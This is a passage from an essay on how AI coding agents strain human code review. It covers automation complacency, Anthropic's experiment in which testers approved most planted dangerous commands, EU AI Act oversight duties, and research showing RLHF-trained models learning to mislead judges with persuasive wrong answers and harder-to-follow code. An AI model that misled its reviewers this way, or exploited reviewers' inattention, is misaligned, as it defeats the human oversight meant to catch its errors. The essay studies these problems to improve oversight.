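| The change was too large or touched too many files | 60% | 13% | More often |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% | More often |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% | More often |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% | More often |
| The code looked correct but was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% | More often |
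| I found problems the author should have caught | 35% | 28% | No clear change |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% | No clear change |
| The code did not follow the project's conventions | 33% | 34% | No clear change |
| I lacked the author's intent or reasoning | 31% | 33% | No clear change |
| The description did not give me the context I needed | 20% | 47% | Less often |

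AI doesn't seem to have made every part of reviewing worse. Respondents reported much better descriptions, fewer repeated mistakes, and fewer replies that failed to address their comments.

Respondents said that authors are now more often unable to explain a change when a reviewer asks about it, but that reviewers are no more likely than before to lack the author's reasoning. The most likely reason is that models now write many of the descriptions, so a reviewer can learn what a change is for from text that the change's author may not have thought about much. The result about authors is the important one for the "answering" version of an understanding requirement. In the survey, 24% of respondents said that authors could not explain a change at least half the time.

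Reviewers have also changed what they look at. In the survey, 71% agreed that their reviewing had moved towards higher-level concerns, such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Similarly, 56% agreed that they put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed the shift because AI tools now deal with many small faults before a person sees the code. Others no longer had time to look at details. Skipping details is a good use of a reviewer's time if something reliable has already checked them, but reviewers who skip them for lack of time understand less of the change. The survey can't distinguish between these two reasons.

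One interviewee described a change in which AI fixed the original problem but broke something in how nearly everyone views their mail. The team noticed only after merging the change. A reviewer who looked only at its intent would have found nothing wrong.

One interviewed developer reported reviewing 100 pull requests a week in six to ten hours, or about four to six minutes each. Another reviewed 30 in one or two hours, or two to four minutes each. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer can read about 27 lines in four minutes. That would cover the median change at Google in 2018, but 47% of the survey's respondents said changes were too large at least half the time. The two developers may be skimming some changes and studying others, which is a sensible way to use limited time, but their average time per change is too short to understand a large one.

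In this survey, AI review tools did not appear to help people keep up. Of all respondents, 82% had used AI to review code. Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much people used such tools or saw their comments, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, but this is weak evidence that the tools cause it, because people with too much to review have the most reason to try them. One interviewee had built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day.

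Yet most users thought the tools helped, with 78% saying the quality of their reviews had improved and 4% saying it had got worse. On speed, 68% said they had become faster and 11% said they had slowed down. Reviewers can be faster than before and still fall further behind, as they would if c rose by half while V tripled. Some of the extra speed may also come from less careful review, since 46% worried at least half the time that they hadn't looked closely enough at a change after relying on AI.

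Newman and colleagues asked people for their impressions and did not measure reviews. Respondents had to remember what reviewing was like before AI, and those who feel overwhelmed now may remember it as calmer than it was. Only 9% of those who received the email took part, possibly the most frustrated or the most interested. "No clear change" can also mean that 300 answers were too few to detect one. The finding on thoroughness is harder to dismiss because people don't usually exaggerate how carelessly they work, so 47% may, if anything, be too low.

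The interview and survey results also differ. Interviewees complained of repeated mistakes and of authors who passed comments to an agent without understanding them, while survey respondents saw repeated mistakes and unhelpful replies less often than before. Newman and colleagues suggest that people who review a lot may see more of these problems. If so, a company's average review capacity is misleading, because what matters is the time of a few experienced people, who can't easily pass on what they know to colleagues with time to spare.

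### Did reviewers ever understand everything?

Reviewers missed things long before AI, so an obvious objection to the strict rule is that it compares the present with an idealized past. *Systematic Improvement of Technical Reviews in Large-Scale Systems Development* (Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues) reports an analysis that found shortcomings in the review process behind 66% of the defects examined. Sometimes nobody had held a review, or reviewers had covered only part of the work or prepared badly. Fixing those defects took 73% of all bug-fixing effort.

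This is a good objection to the claim that code review used to guarantee understanding. It is a weaker objection to requiring people to understand AI work, because the author of a change usually had to understand it to write it, even if the reviewer only skimmed it.

The model's H never included that understanding, because nobody counted writing as review. Writing also limited V, since people generally write code more slowly than they can read it, so V could not get very far ahead of what a group could understand. When agents write the code, people lose both the understanding that came from writing and the limit on V, and an inattentive reviewer may be the only person who has looked at the code.

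Reviewers also can no longer rely on an author's track record to decide how closely to check code. One person interviewed by Newman and colleagues said they used to go easier on coworkers whose code usually worked. Now they have to examine every pull request as if an intern had written it, because they can't tell how much attention the author paid. This lowers c even when the code is good.

The harder version of the objection is that the missing understanding may do little harm. Wilmers and colleagues compared agent-written code with code the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, the Korean summary, people later deleted or reverted the two kinds at similar rates. This is fairly reassuring about obvious faults, but people revert only what they notice, and a low revert rate does not show whether anyone could repair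 the code or explain the decisions in it. The evidence also comes from a company whose engineers know AI tools well and have unusually good access to them.

### How far can capacity rise?

Better descriptions should raise c, and Newman and colleagues' respondents say that descriptions have improved. Of those who described how they used AI for review, 79% used it to understand a change or guide their reading. A summary that locates the retry logic and lists the files that contain only renamed variables could easily save the shop's reviewer an hour.

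But a summary can also raise c by changing what c measures. Someone who reads a one-page account of the payment fix may understand that it retries failed payments and checks for duplicates, but they won't learn that the agent chose a thirty-second wait unless the summary includes it. They cover many more lines per hour, but whether they have satisfied the rule depends on which decisions the shop wanted a person to know about.

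Making changes smaller is the oldest remedy, and the Cisco figures support it. The programmer apenwarr, in *You'll like it*, recommends breaking a large AI-written change into patches of 500 lines and reviewing them one at a time. This helps a reviewer who would lose track of a 5,000-line change, but the reviewer still has to read all 5,000 lines. Apenwarr adds that some changes are hard to split into small steps. Each patch may make sense on its own while the reason for all of them is clear only from the whole change, as happened with DataFusion's subqueries.

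Reducing the amount of code to review is more effective than trying to read it faster. Lamb's questions led one author to cut a change from more than 1,200 lines to 191, which left the reviewer with about 84% less code to read. At Meta, however, changes have become twice as long as they were a year earlier. Few companies seem to be limiting the size of changes. Only 18% of the respondents who told Newman and colleagues about their strategies had used or seen a rule that blocks overly large or complex pull requests.

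Companies can also raise H. The median respondent reviewed for six to ten hours a week, so a company could increase its capacity roughly four to seven times by having its developers review all week. It could make that gain only once, and the developers would then have no time to decide what their agents should build.

The larger difficulty is that improvements in c and H tend to happen once, while V has been growing continuously. If output per developer keeps rising 3.1-fold a year, as the Meta figures imply, doubling the speed at which people understand code offsets about seven months of growth. At the rate merged changes increased at Anthropic between May and early September, it would offset about six weeks, or somewhat longer after allowing for new staff.

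## Why do people approve work they have not understood?

Lack of time explains some careless approvals, but people with plenty of time also stop checking a system that has been right often enough. Psychologists studied this long before coding agents existed, mostly in pilots and industrial plant operators. They distinguish automation complacency, which is checking an automated system less because you have come to expect it to be right, from automation bias, which is following the system's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. If the shop's reviewer doesn't open the test results for the payment fix because the agent's code is usually fine, she is being complacent. If she opens them, sees a failed test and approves the fix anyway because the agent described the failure as harmless in its summary, she is showing automation bias.

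### Watching a system that is usually right

The best-known experiment on complacency is reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). In a PC flight simulation, 40 people steered and managed fuel by hand for four half-hour sessions while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. They were supposed to notice the malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

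After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. When participants only had to monitor the routine, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. So they were capable of monitoring it, but neglected to do so when other work competed for their attention and the routine had behaved predictably.

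Code review is often like the bad condition in this experiment, because in both a busy person has to look for failures in something that seldom fails. The shop's reviewer has her own work to do, and she has little reason to put it aside to check an agent that has written decent code for three months. The comparison is loose, since watching gauges for half an hour is quite different from reading a program at one's own pace.

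Using more experienced reviewers or training them better may not solve the problem. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and found complacency in both experts and novices, which simple practice did not overcome. They also examined automation bias, which leads people to overlook problems that the system failed to point out and to follow its wrong recommendations. It affects experts and novices, both individually and in teams, and neither training nor instructions prevent it.

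Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both problems largely to attention, which helps explain why expertise protects so little against them. Experts are more likely to recognise a faulty retry rule if they examine it, but knowing a lot about payments doesn't make them examine it. They may even have better reason to look elsewhere, because they know how rarely the system fails.

### The jobs that automation leaves to people

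Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that the problem starts with how engineers divide up the work. They automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In a chemical plant, for example, the operator watches the automatic controls and takes over when they fail.

People are badly suited both to monitoring an automated plant and to taking over in an emergency. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants used to make operators log readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators who no longer control the plant by hand lose the skill to do it, along with their sense of what the plant is doing at the moment. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before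 their shift to get that sense. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for this and probably needs more skill than usual.

Engineers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person, and then ask a person to check that it is making them correctly. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". Even an alert operator can't follow the decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. In 1983 Bainbridge was already describing something close to an understanding requirement. If people must monitor the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed that they can follow, even if this is less efficient.

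Unlike a plant operator, the shop's reviewer can spend all afternoon on the payment fix without risking an accident. But she is just as likely to lose her skills. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have that experience. Similarly, most people who review agents' code today learned to program by writing code themselves.

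### Rare faults are easier to miss

People may also miss faults because faults are rare. In visual search, where people look for a target in a picture, they miss a larger share of targets when fewer pictures contain one. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues in which the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30% when the proportion of pictures containing one fell from 50% to 1%. This happens even when people can look for as long as they like, because they give up sooner and want stronger evidence before they call something a target.

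Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether professionals have the same problem. Over nine months they slipped 100 breast X-rays, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital, where about 1% of X-rays showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session, so half of the X-rays they saw showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the session.

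The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was. In the session, the radiologists knew they were in a study, and their answers couldn't affect a patient. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real, but they did worse there. This is a fairly good reply, although people often concentrate harder when they know someone is testing them.

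Some targets appear much less than 1% of the time. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a game about finding illegal items in luggage spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A specific kind of fault in code can be just as rare, even when faults overall are more common. If one change in 200 is harmful, perhaps only one in 10,000 is harmful because it retries a payment at the wrong moment.

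None of these experiments used code, and working through a program's logic is different from scanning a picture. The findings probably apply best to a reviewer who skims a change to see whether anything looks wrong.

### How seldom careful reading pays

Suppose that one in 200 of the agent's changes is harmful, so that the reviewer sees 199 good changes for every bad one. If she approved everything unread, she would be right 99.5% of the time. Suppose also that careful reading takes her an hour longer than skimming and raises her chance of catching a harmful change from 20% to 80%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the reward for careful reading shrinks as the AI improves:

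| Harmful changes | Extra hours of reading per extra fault caught | Chance that 200 changes include no harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 33 | Under 0.01% |
| 1 in 200 | 333 | 37% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 3,333 | 90% |

The middle column is one hour divided by the product of the fault rate and 0.6, the gain in her chance of catching a fault. At one fault in 200 changes, she spends more than eight working weeks on extra reading for each additional fault she finds. This could easily be worthwhile for the shop, because a fault that charges thousands of customers twice costs far more than eight weeks of her pay. But she mostly experiences the hours spent, because her colleagues notice a slow review the same day, whereas a fault she let through may turn up months later or never. More than a third of reviewers in her position would go through 200 changes without meeting a fault. The extra reading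 is hard to keep up when it so rarely finds anything, especially under the pressure to review faster that many of Newman and colleagues' respondents reported.

A better AI can lead to better code even if the reviewer stops reading it. Suppose ten of 2,000 changes are harmful and the reviewer catches seven, so three get through. If the AI improves until only one change in 2,000 is harmful, at most one gets through, even if she no longer reads any of them.

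The gain can disappear if volume also grows. At the new rate, 20,000 changes include ten harmful ones, the same number as before. A reviewer who has grown used to good code might catch a quarter of them, so seven or eight would get through, compared with three before. The shop would then have more double charges to refund, even though each change is less likely to be harmful.

### Anthropic's test of approvals

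Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked users for permission before running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that the figure had risen to 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude asked them to approve, so they seem willing to say no when a question looks worth considering.

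A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the experiment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks each command instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped six that the classifier would have allowed. Using both checks would therefore have blocked 943 commands instead of 937.

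Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They seem to have grown complacent during the session, but that doesn't explain why they missed about five in six from the start. They may have already become complacent in their ordinary work.

The testers may also have had little reason to care, because they were working in somebody else's test environment, where a destructive command would not have harmed them. So some may have recognised the danger and approved the command anyway. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder. Anthropic gives no examples of the commands, so it is hard to judge how obvious the danger was.

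Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment when it was making auto mode the default for many customers, and it advertises that business users of the mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Still, the gap is too wide for moderate bias to explain. Even if developers were three times as careful with their own code as the testers were, they would catch about 41% of dangerous commands.

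Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade how much harm the agent had done. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may have chosen to approve commands by hand because they were working on riskier systems. The sample also contained only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data, so the percentages are poor estimates of how often harm occurs overall.

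The experiment is also a poor guide to how many faults people catch in code review. A permission request interrupts someone in the middle of a task and asks about one command, and most people answer it in a moment. A reviewer opens a pull request to examine it, and has a description and test results to hand. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people pay more attention to larger decisions, although someone might reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. The 13.6% is better evidence of what happens when a safeguard consists of many small approvals that hardly ever matter. A requirement to understand AI work could become that kind of safeguard if a company splits agents' work into hundreds of tiny changes and asks for a signature on each.

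Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic had earlier called the classifier arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approves each action by hand, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment suggests that few people review carefully by default, but it doesn't show how well they would review if they tried.

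### A legal duty to stay aware

European law will soon require human oversight of some AI systems, and it mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to do this must be able to:

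- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of their possible tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The Act's oversight requirement is weaker than an understanding requirement in that overseers must know the system's limits and be able to interpret its output, but don't have to be able to explain every result before anyone acts on it. It is also broader, because overseers must have the power to stop the system, which a rule about explaining pull requests doesn't give anybody. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, the Act also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for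 areas such as policing and border control.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

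The clause on awareness looks like the weakest of the five. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instructions don't prevent automation bias, telling overseers about it will do little. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) raise a related problem in *Automation bias in the AI Act*. The Act makes the company that provides a system responsible for enabling awareness, but the bias also depends on the system's design and the setting in which people use it. They argue that a focus on providers doesn't adequately address these factors. The provider of a hiring tool can put a warning on the screen, but it can't control whether the employer expects a recruiter to get through 40 applications an hour. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce.

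Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, makes a more fundamental objection to such duties in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot do what most of them require. Green argued that the policies also do harm, because the promise of a human overseer legitimises systems that an agency might otherwise have had to justify or give up, and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the results. Green wants agencies to show that using an algorithm is appropriate, and that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan.

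Anthropic's figures can illustrate how a safeguard might backfire in this way. Suppose an approval step stops 13.6% of an agent's dangerous commands. If a company gives its agents access to more systems because it has that step, and the number of dangerous commands rises by 16%, slightly more of them get through than with neither the approval step nor the extra access.

Whether this happens depends on what people believe about the safeguard. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes someone who complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI. But a company that knew its reviewers missed most faults might limit what its agents could do and keep the reviewers for other reasons, such as sharing knowledge. Green's argument is therefore strongest against oversight whose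 success nobody measures. It is less persuasive against Article 14's stop button, which is useful to someone who has noticed a problem, however they noticed it.

### Keeping reviewers attentive

One way to reduce automation bias is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think first in an experiment with 199 participants. These methods reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than simply showing an explanation did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the methods that helped most.

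Before opening the agent's 1,200 lines, the reviewer at the shop could write down how a double charge happens and what a fix must handle. She would then have something to compare the code with, and a persuasive summary would influence her less. This takes time, though. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. Writing down expectations first is probably worth the effort for a payment system but not for a spelling correction.

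A related idea is to ask reviewers for the most suspicious part of a change instead of asking whether anything is wrong. Taylor and colleagues tested the equivalent in visual search by having people pick the item that most resembled the target. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that this eliminated the extra misses for rare targets. But the extra misses came back when other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was a target. A reviewer might likewise point to the thirty-second wait as the riskiest line in the change and then decide that it is fine.

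Many countries require airports to use software that projects fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and then tells screeners whether they spotted the weapons. Becker and colleagues tested the principle on students searching for a letter T among Ls, where real targets were rare. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a target and gave feedback on those, students found more of the real targets. In an experiment with two possible targets, T and O, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

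When all the planted targets were of one kind, people improved only at finding that kind. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at items resembling the targets they had seen most often, but didn't examine more items overall. This suggests that planting code with missing error checks would mainly teach reviewers to find that kind of mistake.

In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) compared having two people read every image to having one person read them with many planted targets mixed in. With planted targets, people found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they got better at telling the two apart. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial. Accepting more false alarms to catch more real problems might make more sense in code review, where a false alarm usually leads to a short conversation,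 than in breast screening, where it can lead to further tests on a healthy patient.

Planted faults can also expose reviewers who approve work without reading it closely, even if they don't make anyone more attentive. A reviewer who approves five in a row is evidently doing this, and the shop would then have the kind of evidence Green asks for. The shop would need a reliable way to remove the faults before they reached customers, and it should tell reviewers that it plants them. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the system.

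Some simpler measures have worked poorly in visual search. According to Becker and colleagues, making people wait before answering did not eliminate the extra misses, and neither did showing them which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at. A minimum review time would therefore probably achieve little, since a reviewer can leave the page open and answer email. The evidence on adding a second person is mixed. Chen and Howe cite a study in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets.

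Reducing the load has better support. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, complacency disappeared when people had only one task. Handing control back to the operator from time to time can also prevent it, according to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift to maintain their skills. Similarly, a programmer could write part of the payment code herself every few weeks.

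The case for rotating reviewers is more indirect. The decline in Anthropic's experiment suggests that replacing a reviewer after a few dozen approvals would help somewhat, but fresh testers still let through about 83% of the dangerous commands. A new reviewer also has to learn what the last one knew, so rotating too often could leave the shop with alert reviewers who don't understand its payment system. Giving one knowledgeable person an uninterrupted morning to review a few important changes seems more promising, but the other changes then have to wait or go in without her review.

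## Does a good explanation show that the author understands?

If reviewers rarely study changes closely, a group can ask each change's author to explain it and treat the explanation as evidence that at least one person understands the work. This evidence used to be fairly reliable, because people who could explain a piece of code had usually written it. Now the agent that writes the code can also write a clear explanation of it.

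Suppose the core of the shop's 1,200-line payment change is this function, in the programming language Python:

```python
def charge(order, bank):
    key = order.id
    for attempt in range(3):
        reply = bank.pay(order.total, key, wait=30)
        if reply == "paid":
            return True
    return False
```

The function requests payment of the order's total from the bank, waits up to thirty seconds for a reply, and tries up to three times. Each request carries the order number as a key, and the bank charges only once per key, so a retry doesn't charge the customer again if the bank takes the payment but its reply gets lost. The shop confirms the order if the function returns True and tells the customer that the payment failed if it returns False.

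The agent's description reads, "Retries failed payments up to three times. A key prevents duplicate charges." Both sentences are true, but the programmer could repeat them without knowing what a key is. She could also wrongly believe that she understands the function until a colleague asks her to go through it line by line.

Or she could understand the description and still not understand the code. If all three replies get lost, the function returns False even though the bank has taken the money once, so the shop tells the customer that the payment failed. The customer may then place a new order, which has a new number, and pay twice. She set out to prevent double payments, but nothing in the description would show her that they can still happen.

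### People overrate their own understanding

The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil tested how well people judge what they understand. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

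People rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after they wrote explanations of them. They overestimated this understanding more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Researchers have found this "illusion of explanatory depth" in experts as well as novices. A program is a mechanism, so an author's honest statement that they understand it is weak evidence that they do.

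Part of the trouble may be that people confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how pairing a phone with a speaker works and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. The shop's programmer may know that the key prevents duplicate charges and mistake this for knowing how it does so.

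AI could make the illusion worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. This is plausible, but the essay does not present it as a finding.

Rozenblit and Keil's result is also a reason to ask for explanations, because participants discovered the gaps in their knowledge by trying to write down what they knew. The programmer gets this benefit only if she writes the explanation herself. LLVM's advice that contributors write their own descriptions therefore makes sense even if a model would write better ones.

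### What programmers learn from work an AI helped them finish

Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) measured how well people understand code they have just finished with an AI's help. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. One was a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and the other retrieves records and handles missing ones. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write complete, correct solutions. Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI.

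The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17.) People with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance. Everyone with the assistant completed both programs, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. A manager who judged the two groups by their finished work would have thought the group that understood less was doing slightly better.

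The gap was widest on questions about finding errors and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. They hadn't planned this comparison, so it is only suggestive. Most requests for an explanation resemble the reading questions, since the author has to say what the code does. If the pattern holds, much of the loss of understanding won't show in people's explanations.

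Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of people's screens and sorted those with the assistant by how they had used it:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
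| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a little at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people who used the assistant to explain things averaged about 69% on the quiz, roughly the same as those who had no AI. The twelve who relied on it to write or fix their code averaged about 33%. These groups are small, and people chose for themselves how to work, so more curious people may have asked more questions and learned more. The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

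Still, the two highest scorers worked almost exactly like the four people who had the assistant write everything. The difference was that the top two asked follow-up questions. A reviewer who saw only the submitted code could not have told the two groups apart.

Access to AI doesn't always reduce learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which students who had studied with AI did better on a test taken without it, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. Students with AI access broke the test's rules more often, but the advantage remained when the researchers excluded everyone who broke them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, reports that the gains were concentrated among students who had the assistant explain concepts. Students who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer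 had it. The review also covers a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which people did worse on their own after AI help, mainly if they had asked for solutions instead of hints.

These comparisons between ways of using AI were mostly made after the fact, but they agree with Shen and Tamkin's. People tend to keep what they learn when they use AI to get explanations, but not when they use it to get finished work. Requiring authors to understand what they submit could therefore do some good just by giving them a reason to ask the agent questions first.

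People's performance with AI is a poor guide to what they can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had never asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, which would explain some of the difference. People also can't reliably tell how much they have learned. Shen and Tamkin's AI users did report learning less than the others, but the students whose test scores rose with AI didn't rate their own knowledge any higher.

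### Explanations can make wrong work convincing

In the cases so far, the agent's explanation was true. If it is false, an author who passes it on may mislead the reviewer as well. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how a standard training method can produce convincing wrong answers without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. If raters sometimes mistake persuasive wrong answers for correct ones, training can make those answers more likely too.

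In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote short programs, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each was correct. The students could run the programs and write their own tests. Both groups saw work from before and after training without knowing which was which.

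| Task and source of the training signal | Judges' error rate | Wrong work that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general ratings of chatbots | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more accurate, but people approved them more often. In the first row, readers made more errors after training than they would have by guessing at random. The readers used the full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so neither group was being lazy.

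After training, the passage model became more convincing when it invented or selected evidence, and its arguments for wrong answers no longer contradicted themselves. The programs became harder to follow, with fewer separate, named parts. Judges who couldn't follow the logic wrote tests instead, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

These models were small even for 2024, and the programming result is less surprising than it sounds. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem, which probably taught it to pass easy tests. The three-minute limit also made the readers depend on the arguments. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,750 words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would get through only 750. This makes the experiment an unfair measure of human judgement in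 general, but quite a good imitation of a reviewer with too much to review.

Training doesn't have to make a model mislead people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of approved ones, the model became more accurate and misled people far less. Developers can also train models to make their work easier to check. The risk is greatest when developers train on the approval of people in a hurry, which is roughly what a company would be doing if it trained its coding agent on which pull requests its reviewers merged.

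The experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suggested that explanations may give limited protection against wrong advice even when nobody has optimised them to persuade. Lin and colleagues suggest that fluent answers lead people to stop checking once an answer sounds right, rather than after they have tested it against counterexamples.

Withholding the conclusion may help. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), people learned more when an AI gave them an explanation but left them to find the answer than when they got only minimal feedback. A second experiment with 270 people found the same. These experiments measured learning, not reliance, so they don't show that people would catch more wrong advice this way. But the shop could easily try it by having the agent's description explain how a double charge happens and leave the reader to work out whether the code prevents one.

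### STOC asks authors for a video

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is now running a large-scale test of explanation. It is one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, a mathematical field whose papers consist largely of proofs. Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that more works comparable in quality to papers at major conferences are being done almost entirely by AI. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee for the 2027 conference worries about authors who solve important problems with AI but couldn't explain the result, say why anyone studies the problem, or answer basic questions after a talk.

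Every paper submitted to STOC 2027 must come with a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for the main ideas behind the proofs, the technical difficulties and how the authors overcame them. Authors may use AI to prepare slides and organise the talk, but a human author must give it. The committee also publishes the submissions with their authors' names, partly so that people stand behind their work. Each author may submit at most five papers. Under the STOC call for papers, the written paper remains the main object of review.

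A recorded talk is only slightly harder to fake than a written description, because the author can rehearse a script that an AI wrote and nobody can interrupt to ask why a step is necessary. A rehearsed speaker may still emphasize the wrong points or skip the hard part, and an expert might notice. Rehearsing a half-hour technical talk probably also teaches the author something, which serves the committee's aim of having speakers who understand their results.

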